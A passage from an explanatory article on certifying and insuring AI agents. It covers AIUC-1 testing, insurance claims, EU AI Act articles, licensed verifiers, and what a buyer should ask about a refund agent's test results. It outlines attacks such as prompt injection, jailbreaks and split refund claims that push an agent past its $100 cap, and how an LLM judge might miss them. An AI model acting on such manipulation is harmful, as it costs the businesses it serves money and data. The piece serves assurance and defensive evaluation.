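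Neely advises company directors to ask who insures their AI vendors and what the policies exclude. The shop should also ask about the deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. With a $10,000 deductible, the insurer would pay nothing towards a $90 refund, or even the $4,500 that an attacker could obtain by using one delivery note on 50 orders. With a $1 million limit, a leak that cost $5 million would leave $4 million uncovered. If the agent's vendor holds the policy, the shop may have to show that the vendor is legally liable before the shop receives anything.

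Dattani suggested avoiding some of those disputes with parametric cover, in which the insurer pays an agreed sum as soon as a defined event happens. A policy for the refund agent might pay $1,000 whenever the payment system records a refund above the cap. The insurer and the policyholder wouldn't have to argue about the size of the loss, though the payment might not match it.

Kvist pointed out that many ordinary cyber policies don't mention AI, so without a dedicated policy the shop may not know whether it is covered for a breach that an agent caused. Similar uncertainty over computer-related losses in the 2000s took years of lawsuits to settle.

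### Whether certified agents cause fewer claims

Insurance claims could show whether certified agents do less harm in use, which simulated attacks cannot show, however many are run. Claims reflect attacks by real attackers, including those who adapt, on the agent that customers use. They also reflect ordinary mistakes, and they measure failures in money rather than in severity grades the company defined.

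Insurance claims data also has gaps. Companies don't claim for leaks they haven't noticed or for losses below the deductible. Dattani said companies were often writing off small losses from AI without telling their insurers. Claims also arrive late, and by the time there are enough to analyse, the vendor may have replaced the model twice.

Any claims record for AIUC-1 is still short, because the ElevenLabs policy was less than ten months old at the start of December 2026. Suppose 4% of uncertified agents cause a claim each year and certification halves that to 2%. If an insurer covered 100 agents of each kind for a year, there would be about a one in four chance that the certified group had at least as many claims as the uncertified group. The insurer would need about 1,140 agents of each kind for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

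Even a clear difference might not be due to the certificate. Careful companies are more likely to apply for one, and their agents would probably cause fewer claims anyway.

A comparison among certified agents would be more informative. If agents with high failure rates in the first round of tests later cause more claims, the tests are measuring something that matters in use. Otherwise, running 5,000 tests instead of 1,000 doesn't help much. AIUC is unusually well placed to make and publish this comparison because it both runs the tests and works with the insurers, the combination of roles that Korman criticises.

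A low premium is weaker evidence than it looks. Neely writes that "the premium becomes the audit", because an insurer has to put a price on jailbreaks and leaks. But if the insurer estimates losses from the simulated attacks, as Dattani suggests, the premium largely reflects the test results. It becomes separate evidence only as the insurer adjusts it in response to real claims.

### What the accountants add

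The AICPA and AIUC describe their combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Only licensed accounting firms can issue SOC 2 reports, so a firm that wants to do both parts presumably needs both an accounting license and AIUC's accreditation. Sensiba already has both (Sensiba, 2026).

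The Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* argues that accountants have the credibility and skills to evaluate AI systems. Their professional rules help with one of Zeltser's concerns, because an American accountant who issues a SOC 2 report has to be independent of the vendor being audited and can be disciplined for breaking that rule. But the rule covers only the accountant's relationship with the vendor, so Korman's objection to AIUC's own position remains as long as AIUC chooses and runs the attacks.

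Accountants could add more independence by checking the attack tests themselves. An accountant could rerun a random sample of the 3,000 refund tests, have people read 300 transcripts that the judge passed, and plant some failures to see whether AIUC's procedure catches them. That would take far less work than repeating all the tests.

### What the law accepts

Mindgard notes that AIUC-1 certification doesn't by itself demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act. Two parts of the Act address similar subjects but apply to different companies.

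Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. Their developers have to evaluate them, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The shop doesn't take it on by connecting the developer's model to a refund tool.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess credit, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resilience against people who try to exploit their weaknesses. It sets no required number of simulated attacks and no maximum failure rate. The Act as passed in 2024 applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for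 uses such as hiring.

An agent that only issues refunds probably isn't high-risk. If the retailer also used it to rank job applicants, Article 15 would become relevant, and a certificate based on refund attacks would be little help.

Under the Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard can gain a legal presumption of compliance. A European standards body writes such a standard at the Commission's request, and the EU then lists it in its Official Journal. AIUC-1 is a private company's standard and is not harmonised, so its certificate creates no presumption. A company can still include the test records in the technical documentation it keeps for regulators, who would judge them like any other evidence.

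Private contracts can give the certificate some legal force. If the retailer's contract requires the vendor to stay certified, losing the certificate may let the retailer end the contract. Mindgard says that a failed quarterly test puts the certificate at risk and that AIUC publishes no grace period, so the contract should specify what happens while the certificate is at risk.

### Licensed verifiers and compulsory insurance

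American lawmakers are considering ways to give private checks more legal weight, mostly for the developers of the largest models. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* compares two approaches.

Under the first, the government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations to certify developers against them. Supporters argue that these verifiers would understand the technology better than a government agency and could update their methods faster than lawmakers can change a rule. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would also report to federal overseers. Connecticut has already passed a law setting up a pilot with up to five verifiers. Certification by these verifiers would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability.

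Licensing verifiers addresses one weakness of AIUC-1, because the government can revoke a lax verifier's licence. But LawAI objects that developers would typically still choose and pay the organisation that certifies them. Competition can make this worse even if every verifier is honest, because a developer can go to several verifiers and show only the best result, which is like retesting an agent until it passes. An agent with a 22% chance of passing one verifier's tests would have a 71% chance of passing at least one of five.

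The government could prevent this by assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a fund that all developers contribute to, or at least by requiring developers to disclose every attempt.

LawAI prefers the second approach, compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money, so it has a reason to hire a strict tester and keep checking after the policy begins. Dattani makes a similar argument against laws that would protect certified companies from liability, as California's SB 813 would have done. He said the bill, which has since failed, didn't make companies take responsibility for the risks they create. AIUC would benefit from more demand for insurance, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

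Insurers also compete for customers, and an insurer that charges too little may not find out for years. Losses from AI could arrive together, because thousands of agents may run on one language model and a single new jailbreak could work on all of them. That risk is much harder to spread than the risk of house fires, which are mostly independent.

The largest losses may exceed what insurers can pay. Kvist's model for covering them is American nuclear insurance, which every plant operator has to buy. The operator is liable even when a supplier caused the accident, but only up to about $15 billion, and the government covers the rest. Such a limit makes insurance possible, but the insurer has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond it.

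Compulsory insurance seems the better way to keep testers strict about refunds, small leaks and bad advice, because claims would arrive often enough to expose a lenient tester. Rules that a government enforces before anything goes wrong matter more for disasters that might happen once in decades, because an insurer could collect premiums for years on a bad assessment. A government could also combine the two by licensing the testers and letting the insurer, instead of the developer, choose among them.

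### What a buyer should ask to see

KPMG's certificate shows how much a buyer may still need to ask after reading an announcement. CFO Dive reports that KPMG's aIQ Capture platform went through more than 900 technical tests, which found no critical or major vulnerabilities. The tests covered hallucinations, high-risk subjects, content safety, prompt injection and other scenarios. If all 900 were independent and each could have revealed a serious failure, the upper bound on the rate of such failures is 0.33%. If only a fifth of them were prompt injections, the bound for prompt injection is 1.7%.

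A buyer who wants to know more could ask for the following, shown here with useful answers for the refund agent:

| Ask for | A useful answer |
|---|---|
| Scope | The agent and model versions, both tools, the $100 limit and every source the agent reads |
| Test counts by category | 1,000 unauthorised-refund tests, made up of 100 scenarios run ten times each, with the number of tries an adaptive attacker had |
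| Failures by severity | Counts for every class, definitions written before the first run, and blocked attempts listed separately |
| The judge's error rate | The share of planted failures it caught and the share of harmless runs it flagged |
| Repairs | First-round failures, what the vendor changed, and results on attacks it hadn't seen |
| Latest retest | The date, the version tested and the failures in each category |
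| Interests | Who paid the tester, who advised on repairs, and who earns a commission on the insurance |
| Insurance | The policyholder, limit, deductible and exclusions |

The judge's error rate is probably the least familiar item, but it is inexpensive to measure. If the judge catches all of 60 independent planted failures, the rule of three gives a lower bound of 95% on its sensitivity. The planted failures should include subtle ones, such as a claim split across three refunds.

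A buyer may read the final result differently after seeing the repair history. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that some kinds of attack succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round, and that AIUC often sees failure rates drop by 90% after repairs. A 90% drop from 25% would leave a 2.5% success rate, which gives an attacker an even chance of succeeding within about 28 independent tries.

A large buyer can also ask for a test in its own environment. Kvist said AIUC was experimenting with certifying a vendor's agent for one customer, such as a bank with its own support policies. The bank could choose and pay the tester itself, which would remove much of the conflict of interest. A small shop can't afford that, but it can ask for the report the vendor gives its larger customers and check whether the agent in that report can issue refunds.
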